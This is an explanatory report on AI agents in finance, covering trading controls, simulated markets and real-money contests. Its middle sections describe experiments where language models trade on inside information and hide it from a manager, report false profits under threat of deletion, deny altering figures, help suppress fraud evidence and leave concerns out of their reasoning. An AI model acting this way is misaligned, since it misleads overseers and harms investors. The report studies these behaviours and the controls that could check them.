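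The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank extended it to London only in the two weeks after the accident. A $4 billion limit is 69 times the sale that the trader intended, so it stops only very large mistakes. Citigroup also cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, which blocks some smaller ones. The bank had earlier weakened another control, which suspended trading in a share after a large price move, by raising its trigger from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began in March 2020. It had not reviewed the change since.

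The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had been raising concerns about the firm's controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them, a test that might have revealed gaps between the systems.

### Which controls would work on an agent

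Limits on total value and exposure should carry over best to AI agents, because they work the same way whatever led to the order. They would have stopped both Knight's faulty code and Citigroup's typing error, and they would stop an agent that had misread its instructions. The firm would have to enforce them outside the agent, at the last point before the exchange, and make sure the agent couldn't change them. The American rule helps because it already puts the financial limits under the broker's sole control. It would also cover an individual's agent that trades through a broker. But those limits mainly protect the broker from losses, so they wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from losing all of its owner's money.

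Limits on single orders are weaker. Citigroup's $2 billion limit let $196 billion through because the basket consisted of hundreds of separate orders. The trader had not split the basket to avoid the limit, but an agent whose order was rejected might split it to finish its task. The limit therefore has to cover the agent's combined exposure across orders, accounts and products.

An agent could read all 711 lines in moments, and it might well have spotted Knight's 97 e-mails. But an agent that had misunderstood its goal could read every warning and still carry on. Under European law, a firm may override its own limits to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. An agent should not be able to give itself that authorisation, whatever wider rules a firm adopts on human approval.

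The execution throttle needs adapting for AI agents. It counts how often a strategy has run, which is easy for a fixed program but hard for an agent that may act slightly differently each time. Counting orders sent or dollars traded would be more reliable. Comparing output with input is also harder for some agents. SMARS should never have bought more shares than its customers had ordered, but a hedging agent has no customer order to match. A firm could calculate the required hedge separately and compare it with the agent's, though this would miss an error in data that both calculations used.

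A kill switch for an agent must cancel its orders and cut off its market access at the same moment. Otherwise, an agent that checks its position and finds the hedge missing will probably send the orders again. Somebody then has to manage the half-finished position. Somebody also has to notice the problem before the switch can be used. Citigroup's trader noticed by comparing the bank's position with the one the trade should have produced, but when an agent plans the trade, there may be nobody who knows what position to expect.

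Testing probably carries over least well to AI agents. The European regulation requires firms to ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended way. A test of a fixed program shows what it will do when the same situation arises again, but an agent may respond differently the second time, and the provider may have changed the agent's model in between. The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys and must know enough about it to meet its duties, which is hard when the model runs on another company's computers. ESMA (2026) touched on AI in a February briefing on algorithmic trading, but the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the guidance is not binding.

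Limits on size and speed also can't detect a trade that is wrong for another reason. If an agent bought a modest number of shares because it had seen confidential news of a takeover, the order would pass every limit that Knight and Citigroup lacked.

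## A simulated AI trader that hid its use of inside information

In a 2023 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 bought shares for a simulated investment firm after learning of an unannounced merger, then hid the reason from its manager. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported the experiment in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023). Lagarde was almost certainly referring to it in her speech of 1 October 2026. According to ECO, she described a model that traded on inside information although it knew that management disapproved, and concealed its motive.

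### The scenario and its results

The model plays Alpha, an automated system that manages a portfolio for an invented firm, WhiteStone. It has simulated tools for analysing the market, trading and sending messages, and it is under pressure to perform. Public information suggests leaving the firm's holding in another company, Linear Group, as it is. Then Sally, an inside source, tells Alpha that Linear Group is about to merge. Alpha decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to its manager, Amy. If it has traded and hidden the tip, Amy asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. Nobody tells the model to use the tip or to lie about it.

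Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) re-ran the scenario on seven open-weight models released in 2024 and early 2025, and their paper, *When Agents Collude*, gives the fullest recent figures. They wrote everything up to the decision in advance, including the tools' results, so that every model faced the same situation. They combined four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model, for 14,000 runs in all. Another 14,000 runs used teams of three agents: one gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and reported to Amy.

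Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Of those that traded, 90.8% hid the tip in their report, and 96.5% of those kept up the deception when Amy asked. So 31% of single-agent runs ended with an insider trade, a false report and a second false answer. Teams did all three in 62.2% of runs, mainly because they traded twice as often. Another AI model classified the results, and a person who checked 700 of the runs agreed with it every time.

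These averages are a poor measure of how often a sensibly instructed agent would break the rules, because a quarter of the runs used "ruthless" instructions that allowed deception for profit. The share of runs in which a single agent traded also varied by model, from 14.7% with the best-behaved model to 59.7% with the worst. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger of two DeepSeek models traded less often than the smaller one, but the larger of Google's two Gemma models traded more often.

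### Pressure and the risk of being caught

| What the agent was told or had already done | Single agents that traded | Of those, hid the tip | Teams that traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the target could mean layoffs, shutdown and the agent's deletion | 41.5% | 90.4% | 95.6% |
| Regulators were likely to detect the trade | 22.1% | 89.3% | 61.5% |
| Regulators were unlikely to detect the trade | 45.4% | 88.2% | 67.5% |
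| It had already refused the tip on legal and ethical grounds | 33.1% | 95.3% | 59.7% |
| It had already refused the tip for fear of punishment | 35.0% | 91.4% | 57.0% |

Single agents traded half as often when detection was likely as when it was unlikely, but those that did trade hid the tip just as often. The likelihood of detection hardly affected how teams behaved.

An earlier refusal didn't help much either. In some runs, the transcript already contained Alpha's statement that using the tip would be wrong, but a third of single agents still traded on it, and nearly all of those hid that they had. An agent's confirmation that it understands the rules therefore gives a firm little assurance that it will follow them.

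Onyame and colleagues interpret the teams' results as collusion, and some teams did agree on a false account before answering Amy. The division of work may also explain part of the increase. The information agent's role was to pass on relevant signals, public and private, so the deciding agent received the tip as part of a colleague's normal work. A real firm might divide the work the same way, but the result doesn't show that any three agents working together would be twice as likely to break the law.

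### Newer models and other financial tests

Three other tests from 2026 put models in similar positions. In *Survive at All Costs*, researchers asked four models to calculate a company's results from its accounts and told them they would be dismissed if losses continued. All four reported correctly for the two profitable years, but each sometimes reported a false profit for the three loss-making years. When the researchers asked about the altered figures, three of the four models denied changing them, even when shown the evidence.

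*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models could help suppress evidence of fraud and other crimes for the sake of a company's profits. Most helped. Frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not, but the researchers had based the scenario on an earlier Anthropic experiment, so these models may have been trained on similar examples or recognised the test.

Models can also behave better than people. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared how seven models and human advisers responded to clients eager to invest in frauds. The human advisers held back warnings far more often than the models did, although the researchers had predicted that pressure from clients would make the models hold back. But the models in that study had no misconduct of their own to hide. Onyame and colleagues had no human traders to compare with their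 agents, so their rates don't show whether an AI trader is more or less honest than a human one.

The finding now has much more support than one experiment with GPT-4, because it also holds for several families of open-weight models and in a separate test with company accounts. It is much less certain how today's strongest closed models would act in the insider-trading scenario. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did better, which is a reason not to apply the open-weight rates to the strongest closed models.

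### Was the model playing a part?

Yakov Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, doubts that the 2023 experiment showed a model with a deceptive aim of its own. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), he argues that Scheurer and his colleagues supplied the character, the objective and the pressure, and GPT-4 continued the story. He points out that changing the instructions greatly changed how often it traded. He also notes that chance affects any single answer, because the software running a language model usually picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A false answer may therefore be one the model rated less likely than the truth.

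To get around this, he measured the probabilities before any word was picked, using two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Alpha had already made the insider trade, and he tested whether it would admit to having had the tip. Amy already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other, where a false answer could mislead her. When she didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This is good evidence that the chance to mislead her affected the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. With negative wording, it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

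Another of his tests supports the sceptical view. He gave the models a motive to conceal the tip by telling them to protect the gains and warning that an honest report would reverse the trade. Telling them outright to leave the source out raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. If the models had fully worked out the strategy from the motive, the instruction would have added little.

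Shkolnikov's evidence weakens the claim that these models have deceptive aims of their own, but it does less to reassure a firm that wants to use one. A real firm would also give its agent a role and an objective, in words much like those that introduce Alpha. A false report would mislead the firm's risk manager whether or not the model intended to deceive. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm.

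The fictional setting matters more for predicting what a model would do with real money. If the model treats the scenario as a story, it might act more carefully when it believes the stakes are real. But it might also behave well in a test because it recognises the test, and then act less carefully with real money. The experiments can't show which is more common.

### From the simulation to a real firm

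An agent could make such a trade in a real market only if it had both authority to trade and access to messages that might contain a tip. Few asset managers today give agents even partial authority over trades. A firm might give an agent access to messages with less thought, for example by connecting it to the firm's e-mail so that it can follow news about a company.

The agent then has to act on the tip. The researchers built the scenario to tempt the model, so the simulated rates don't predict how often real agents will trade illegally. A real agent might go for months without seeing a tip, and few firms would threaten to delete it for missing a target. But even a low rate would be a problem for a large firm, because an agent that acted on one tip in ten would make about ten illegal trades for every 100 tips.

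The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that the firm has to believe the agent's account. Amy had only Alpha's report and its answer to her question. A real compliance department can compare trades with later announcements, and a purchase just before a merger looks suspicious whatever the trader says. An agent may even be easier to investigate than a human trader, who can hear a tip over dinner, because the agent receives tips as text that the firm can store and search. Sally's message to Alpha, for example, would have been enough to expose the trade.

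*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes building such checks in layers: software beside each model, controls run by the firm, monitoring by regulators across many firms, and independent audits. Brunnermeier (2026) is more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference. He argues that people may be unable to specify an AI agent's objectives fully or to verify them from outside. But a compliance officer can investigate Alpha without knowing its objectives, using only the order and the message that came before it. Brunnermeier's argument is stronger when an agent bases a trade on thousands of pieces of information and no single message explains it.

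Reading the agent's written reasoning is a less reliable check. Some models in Onyame and colleagues' runs wrote down their intention to conceal, so a reader would have caught them. But in *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulated market for internet memes, models under pressure to survive often left their concerns out of their reasoning. They acknowledged the harm in 49 of 92 memes while trading, but identified 81 of the 92 as harmful when judging them separately.

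These checks mostly work after the trade, when the firm may already have broken the law. One insider trade of ordinary size would not disturb a whole market, but an agent that hides a loss or a breached limit is a greater danger. The models in *Survive at All Costs* hid the company's losses. A risk manager who relied on such an agent's notes would find out late, when the position might be much larger and harder to sell.

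### How far an instruction restricts an agent

In one of the four sets of instructions they tested, Onyame and colleagues explicitly told the agents to act lawfully, avoid deception and refuse any action that involved inside information. The table gives the share of runs in which agents threatened with shutdown traded despite this ban, before and after the researchers trained the models to be more honest.

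| Instructions | Single agents | Single agents after training | Teams | Teams after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ban | 10% | 2% | 91% | 6% |
| Neutral: manage the portfolio well | 32% | 13% | 97% | 55% |
| Put returns and the firm's survival first | 46% | 27% | 98% | 62% |
| Ruthless: deception allowed | 77% | 44% | 96% | 55% |

Before training, a ban of a few sentences cut trading by single agents from 32% under the neutral instructions to 10%, still a higher rate than any compliance department would accept. The ban made almost no difference for teams. A model receives a ban as text, along with the tip, the threats and its colleagues' messages, and nothing in the software guarantees that the ban will outweigh the rest.

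The training began with examples in which a model discloses harmful orders or admits to earlier dishonesty. Each model then wrote its own answers, and the researchers adjusted it, word by word, towards the choices of a smaller model they had already trained to be honest. None of the examples involved insider trading. Scores on three tests of general ability changed little, and the largest fall was about three percentage points.

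Training and the ban worked far better together. Teams with both traded in 6% of runs, compared with 91% for the ban alone and 55% for training with neutral instructions. The training seems to have made the models much more likely to obey the ban. A firm can train an open-weight model this way itself, but if it rents a hosted model, it depends largely on what the provider has done.

How well even a trained agent is restricted depends on its instructions, which somebody can change. A manager trying to meet a target might rewrite them to put returns first. Trained single agents given the ruthless instructions still traded in 44% of runs.

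Controls outside the model work whether or not it follows instructions. A firm could have its order software reject trades in any company on a restricted list, as many already do for their staff. That would have stopped Alpha's trade only if someone had listed Linear Group before the order went out, and in the scenario Alpha was the first to learn of the merger. It would be safer to let the trading agent see only public data and the firm's own positions, and no messages that might contain a tip. The agent would then have no tip to act on or hide, though it would also lose some useful information.

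## Simulated markets in which AI traders collude or sell together

Even if a firm keeps its trading agent away from confidential tips, caps its orders and checks its reports, the agent may still contribute to harm caused by the combined trading of several firms' agents. The agents might collude, meaning that they compete less and earn more at other investors' expense, or they might herd and all sell at once. Both can happen without anyone intending it or firms communicating, and each firm sees only its own orders. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because in real markets it is hard to tell which orders came from AI and what prompted them.

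### Why traders gain by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to test whether trading algorithms would learn to collude without being told to. In each period, a new security trades and then pays out its true value. Two AI traders know that value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to it, such as needing cash. A third group, for example individuals who trade on price charts, buys when the price is below the security's usual value and sells when it is above, regardless of why the price moved. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees the total of the AI and noise orders but can't tell them apart.

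The AI traders have a reason to collude because their own orders move the price. In the paper's main setting, which has many chart traders, each unit bought raises the price by 0.2 cents, if the units of account are dollars. Suppose the security is worth $1 more than usual. The model's formulas then give these results:

| What the two AI traders do | Units bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
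| Both compete | 167 each | 67 cents | $56 each |
| Both hold back, as a perfect cartel would | 125 each | 50 cents | $62.50 each |
| Only one holds back | 125 and 167 | 58 cents | $52 and $69 |

The two traders earn the most in total when both limit their buying, but each can then earn more by buying the competitive amount. People in this position usually need an agreement, or at least a threat, to stop each other from buying more. Collusion also makes the price less accurate. The price moves 67 cents towards the true value when the traders compete, compared with 50 cents under a perfect cartel.

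The AI traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. Each trader keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 scores, and the trader updates one of them after each trade:

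new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The final term makes the trader account for how today's order affects tomorrow's market. The trader picks order sizes at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest score. It has no information about who its rival is or how the market works. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session only when no trader had changed its strategy for a million periods.

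In a market with little noise trading, the AI traders earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. A perfect cartel would have earned 12.5% more than competing traders, so the AI traders captured about three-quarters of the possible gain. If both bought the same amount every time, each would have to buy about 146 units to earn what the AI traders did, and the gap between the price and the true value would widen from 33 cents to about 42.

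### Punishment through prices

With little noise trading and many chart traders, the last price shows whether the AI traders bought heavily. They learned to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade heavily after a large one. A trader that bought too much therefore gained for one period, and then both traders lost profits in a burst of competition.

The traders learned this pattern without being programmed to. Early in training, large orders scored well because the rival was still choosing at random. Once both traders always placed large orders, profits and scores fell. Eventually smaller orders scored better after moderate price moves. Both traders then placed smaller orders, which kept the next price move moderate and reinforced the pattern.

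Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they forced one trader to buy more for a single period. That trader earned more while its rival lost, then both traded heavily in the next period, and the reaction faded after that. Second, they moved the price with an unexpected outside order. An order equal to 0.25% of an AI trader's usual order caused no reaction, but one of 2.5% caused about as strong a reaction as one of 15%, which is consistent with the traders responding to a threshold. Third, they removed the last price from the information the traders could use, and the extra profit fell to zero. The third test is the most convincing because it shows that the extra profit depended on reacting to past prices.

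### A shared learning bias

Punishment stopped working when noise trading was heavy. A typical noise order then moved the price by about 20 cents, compared with a fiftieth of a cent in the quiet market, so each AI trader could learn almost nothing about the other from the last price. The traders still earned more than they would have by competing, because both had learned to be too cautious.

If a trader tries a large purchase just as the noise traders happen to be buying, the price jumps and the trader takes a heavy loss. Its score for large purchases falls so far that it hardly ever tries one again, so the score stays too low. If the noise traders happen to be selling instead, the trader makes an unusually large profit and the score rises too high, but the trader then repeats the order and ordinary results bring the score back down. Since luck affects large orders most, both traders give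 them up, and each profits because the other places smaller orders.

When the researchers forced one trader to buy more in this noisy market, it earned more and its rival did not react. The trader then went back to its smaller orders. A firm that noticed the bias could raise its own profit by correcting it, which makes this form of collusion look easier to break than collusion enforced by punishment through prices. The same bias appeared whenever there were few chart traders, even if noise trading was light.

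Other researchers have found something similar among algorithms that set prices as dealers. According to Colliard in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, these algorithms stop experimenting too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices, so investors may pay more.

The source of the AI traders' profits depended on the market:

| Market | Cause of collusion | Average profit of each AI trader | Who lost the money |
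|---|---|---|---|
| Many chart traders, little noise | Punishment through prices | 54 | Chart traders, 108 |
| Many chart traders, heavy noise | Learning bias | 54 | Chart traders, 88; noise traders, 20 |
| Few chart traders | Learning bias | 0.54 | Noise traders, 1.08 |

The AI traders would have earned most of these total profits even if they had competed, because they knew the true value and the others didn't. Both forms of collusion also harmed the wider market. The more the traders colluded, the less their orders revealed about the true value, the further the price was from it, and the less liquid the market became. Collusion weakened as the researchers raised the number of AI traders towards nine.

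### How far the collusion results apply

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the paper by Dou and colleagues says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair, but the lack of agreement creates a legal problem. Dou and colleagues point out that competition law looks for communication or shared intent, so it may not cover traders who produce the same result without either. The order limits that Knight and Citigroup lacked would not catch these traders either, because a colluding trader's orders are smaller than they should be.

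Training time is a larger obstacle. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second of a normal trading day, the fastest session would take more than three years and the slowest more than 8,000. The researchers reply that hedge funds already train such algorithms in simulated markets, where this takes hours. But the researchers' algorithms trained against each other, while real firms train theirs separately. Two algorithms from different firms are unlikely to have learned matching punishment strategies. The learning bias is more likely to persist under separate training, because it comes from how each algorithm handles its own gains and losses.

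The range of order sizes also affected the results. The 15 sizes ran from slightly below the cartel's amount to slightly above the competitive amount. By the model's formulas, two traders choosing at random from that range would earn about two-thirds of a cartel's extra profit, so the profit figures alone are weak evidence of learned collusion. This matters little in the quiet market, because removing the last price eliminated the extra profit there. In the noisy market, part of the extra profit may come from the limited range.

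Real markets also have more competitors, and nobody in them knows the true value exactly. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say it needs extending to realistic data and to bubbles and crashes. It is still a working paper. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked for a revised version, according to Dou. The results don't directly apply to agents built on language models, which learn most of what they know from text before they trade.

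### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for herding by repeating classic laboratory experiments with models in place of people. In such experiments, traders act in turn. Each has a private clue about a security's value and can see what earlier traders did. Suppose three traders have bought and the fourth has a clue that the security is worth little. A trader who follows the crowd buys anyway. But if the price has already risen to reflect the earlier purchases, the private clue is the only new information, and selling is the better choice.

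Hansen and Lee report that the models followed their own clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades, in which a trader disregards its own information, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's. On this evidence, AI herds less than people do, and wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

However, the models did herd when the researchers guided them to maximise profit in situations where following others was profitable. A firm would almost certainly give its trading agent a profit goal, so this setup may be closer to real use. The models had also picked up some human biases.

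The experiment gave each trader its own information. Agents at real firms may use the same model to read the same news, which would give them effectively the same information, so they could sell together even if none of them copies other traders.

Newer experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six language-model traders through 50 periods of a well-known laboratory market and found that different models behaved very differently. In the original version of this market, people forecast the price and the average forecast helped to set it, so shared optimism could push it up. Earlier experiments suggested that AI traders calm markets, but the paper argues that this result may have come from using too few kinds of agent. A real market would mix people with several providers' models, which might offset or amplify people's mistakes.

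These simulated markets are far simpler than real ones. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have also started using simulations. It would be particularly useful to measure how often agents that share a model make the same mistake under the same market stress, because the danger to the whole market depends heavily on that rate.

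### Twenty firms and one model

Suppose 20 firms each run an agent that has a 5% chance of selling by mistake in a given episode of market stress. On average, one firm makes the mistake. If the firms err independently, the chance that ten or more do so is about one in 90 million. If all 20 run the same model and respond identically, that chance is 5%.

| How the 20 firms share models | Chance that ten or more sell wrongly | Chance that all 20 do |
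|---|---|---|
| One model for all | 5% | 5% |
| Two models, ten firms each | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Four models, five firms each | 1.4% | 1 in 160,000 |
| Five models, four firms each | 0.12% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Twenty models that err independently | 1 in 90 million | Practically zero |

The table assumes that different models err independently and that firms using the same model always act alike. Moving from one model to two nearly doubles the chance that ten or more firms sell, because either model can now cause it, but cuts the chance that all firms sell to one twentieth. With four or five models, both chances are much lower than with one.

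Real firms fall between the extremes, partly because each sets up a shared model differently. Suppose the shared model misreads one episode of market stress in five, and each firm's own setup then blocks three-quarters of the wrong sales. Each firm still has a 5% chance of selling wrongly, but the chance that ten or more sell wrongly together falls from 5% to about 0.3%. That is still more than 200,000 times the figure for independent firms.

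A firm can't find this out by testing its own agent, because the test would show the same 5% error rate in all of these cases. It can't find out from surveys of suppliers either, because firms that share a supplier don't always use the same model.

### From one firm's model risk to common exposure

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the amount outstanding, and the share of that amount they would lose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), adapts this method to AI agents. It defines the expected harm from one agent as the chance of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect. Lee also co-authored the herding study.

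Suppose an agent controls $800 million of shares and has a 5% chance of wrongly selling them during market stress, at a loss of 10%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × $800 million, or $4 million. This is the correct average for one firm, so a risk manager could end the calculation there.

Expected shortfall measures losses in bad cases, here as the average loss in the worst 5% of stresses. For 20 firms that err independently, it is about $13.5 million per firm. For 2,000 independent firms, it is less than $5 million per firm, since individual mistakes average out in a larger group. If every firm runs the same model and responds identically, it is $80 million per firm, whether there are 20 firms or 2,000. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model creates a floor of this kind, and adding more agents does not reduce the bad-case loss below it. The shared model is a common exposure, much as if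 all the firms had lent to the same borrower.

The paper then lets agents affect one another. A fault can spread between them through technical connections, and separating the systems makes that less likely. Agents may also defer to each other's judgement. If they defer more under stress, they can all go wrong together even if they didn't share a fault at the start.

The paper concludes that monitoring and later detection cannot remove the floor, so firms have to limit their shared dependence on any one model in advance. The mathematics relies on assumptions that favor this conclusion, including that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption fits a completed trade better than an order that has not yet been sent. A limit that rejects such an order would count as prevention, so the argument supports the hard limits that Knight lacked. The paper's numbers are only illustrative,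 and fitting the model to real markets remains an open problem.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing features of AI with five sources of system-wide risk, such as firms holding similar assets or borrowing heavily. The report comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Without using a formal model, the committee judged that uniform AI models contribute to four of the five sources. A flaw in a popular model, or a corrupt data update, could make many institutions fail at once, and ordinary stress tests, which trace what banks owe each other, would capture this risk poorly.

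The committee ranks two other features higher: the difficulty of monitoring AI, which contributes to all five sources of risk, and the small number of providers. These rankings are expert judgements and do not estimate the size of any risk. The committee also notes that uniformity is older than AI, since risk managers learn from the same textbooks and four suppliers have more than half the market for financial risk management systems.

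The committee's recommendations include adjusting the capital and cash that firms must hold, strengthening circuit breakers, labelling financial products that use AI, making AI providers and users bear some of the losses, and giving supervisors more staff and better technology. The committee therefore trusts supervision and market-wide trading halts more than Nagaraj and Lee do. The two approaches can work together if supervisors use what they learn to reduce shared dependence before a crisis.

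### Changing one agent leaves the others

A firm worried about herding could remove its agent's ability to sell. But if 20 firms run the same model, the other 19 would still respond identically, and the chance that ten or more sell wrongly would still be 5%. The cautious firm would also be left holding shares while the others drove the price down. The same feedback between selling and falling prices, a form of endogenous risk, occurred in 1987, and no single fund could have stopped it by giving up its own formula.

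Collusion may depend on a capability that every useful trader needs. Dou and colleagues stopped AI traders from punishing each other through prices by hiding the last price from all of them, but a firm can hide it only from its own traders. Hiding it would have done little in the noisy market, where the traders barely used it. The extra profit in that market arises because the traders fail to keep testing larger orders, so there is no harmful skill to remove. The researchers warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity could even strengthen this learning bias.

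Using more varied models would help against herding but wouldn't necessarily prevent collusion. In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it, because different algorithms can learn similar behaviour by trading with each other. Having more competitors would address collusion more directly. Cecchetti and colleagues note that wider use of open-weight models could reduce dependence on a few providers but also make the models harder to oversee.

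An effective restriction has to apply to AI traders as a group. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. A regulator could limit how much trading depends on one model, or test many firms' agents together in the same simulated market stress. Firms are unlikely to do enough of this voluntarily, because a firm that gives up the most popular model pays the full cost of switching while everyone else gets most of the added safety.

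## AI agents trading and paying with real money

Since 2025, some AI agents have traded and made payments with real money, mostly in cryptocurrency and in small amounts. Unlike simulated traders, they pay real fees and can lose someone's savings. The best-documented trial is Alpha Arena, a public contest that the start-up Nof1 opened on 18 October 2025.

### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days without human help. They traded perpetual futures, contracts with no end date whose value follows the price of a coin such as bitcoin. With leverage, a trader puts up only part of a contract's value as collateral, so a small account can hold a large position. If losses use up too much of the collateral, the exchange closes the position.

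In Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices and standard indicators for six coins, along with the state of its account, every two or three minutes. It had no news and no record of past decisions beyond its plans for open positions. It could bet on a rise or a fall, hold, or close a position. For each new position, it chose the size, the leverage, a profit target and a stop-loss, the price at which the position closes automatically to limit the loss. Its goal was to make as much profit as possible.

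One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much leverage magnified potential gains and losses. With about $10,260 in its account, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000. It already held $12,400 of another coin, so its positions totaled 7.7 times its account. The stop-loss was only 1.5% below the purchase price, but hitting it would have cost about $1,030, a tenth of the account. Instead, the price rose 2.8% to the target, and the trade made about $1,840 before fees in under 16 hours.

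Claude still finished the contest with a loss, as did three other models. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* and ForkLog (2025), which relied on a post by Nof1 founder Jay Azhang, report the same two winners but different loss amounts.

| Model | Return, from Protos' figures | Return, from ForkLog's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
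| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* also reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which is consistent with Protos' figure. By either source's figures, the six models together lost more than a quarter of their $60,000.

### What the models did wrong

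The models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades, according to Protos. At that rate, they would need an average win 2.3 to 3 times their average loss to break even before fees. The potential gain on Claude's bitcoin trade was 1.8 times the potential loss, and trades with that ratio break even before fees only if 36% of them win.

Some models also traded too often. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its loss, while Claude made 38 trades. Leverage makes fees larger relative to the trader's own money because the exchange charges them on the whole position. If the fee is 0.05% each way, opening and closing a $50,000 position costs $50, and 20 such trades cost a tenth of a $10,000 account. In earlier trials, fees had cancelled out the models' quick, small gains. Nof1 responded by requiring exit plans, adding leverage and encouraging fewer, larger positions.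 The larger, leveraged positions also made each mistake more expensive.

Nof1 tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence, but that confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance. Qwen reported the most confidence and often took positions several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. It also set the tightest stop-losses, which ordinary price swings triggered more often. Grok and DeepSeek set the loosest, which let leveraged losses grow. In trials, Gemini often dropped its exit plan and closed positions early.

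These habits don't explain the ranking. Qwen finished first even though it took the largest positions, set the tightest stops and paid the most in fees ($1,654). Nof1 also saw many of the habits in trial runs, so they are better evidence of how the models tend to trade than of why a particular model lost.

Other faults would matter in almost any financial job. Several models read a list of prices in the wrong time order, even though the instructions stated the order. A smaller Qwen model miscalculated its profit target, noticed the error and then kept the position instead of taking the profit. When Nof1 temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row, the model made a token change to its plan and then went back to holding.

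### Why the contest can't rank the models

DeepSeek was up 40% two days into the trading contest, with positions worth about five times its account, according to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits* (2025). It had doubled its money by 27 October but finished only 5% up a week later, so its result depended heavily on when the contest ended.

A rough calculation suggests that luck could matter a lot. If a model's positions are worth five times its account and coin prices typically move 3% a day, the account moves about 15% a day. Over 17 days, chance alone would typically move it by about 60% in either direction. Qwen's gain is well within that range, and GPT-5's loss is near its edge. Even an excellent trader, whose average yearly return equals the volatility of that return, would need about four years to show skill by the usual statistical standard, and Alpha Arena lasted about 1% of that time.

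In the next round, in late 2025, Nof1 had eight models trade American technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, with $10,000 per model in each. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the models together lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 returned 12% and made money in all four contests, so the other seven models had only two profitable results between them. GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. The developers of these top three models had taken the bottom three places in the cryptocurrency round, but with older models and in a different market.

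Grok's four wins are better evidence of skill than anything in the first round. If each result had an independent six-in-32 chance of being a profit, the chance that any of the eight models would profit in all four contests would be about 1%. But the results weren't independent, because a good bet on technology stocks could pay off in all four. Grok also traded far less than some rivals. Under one set of instructions, it made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418.

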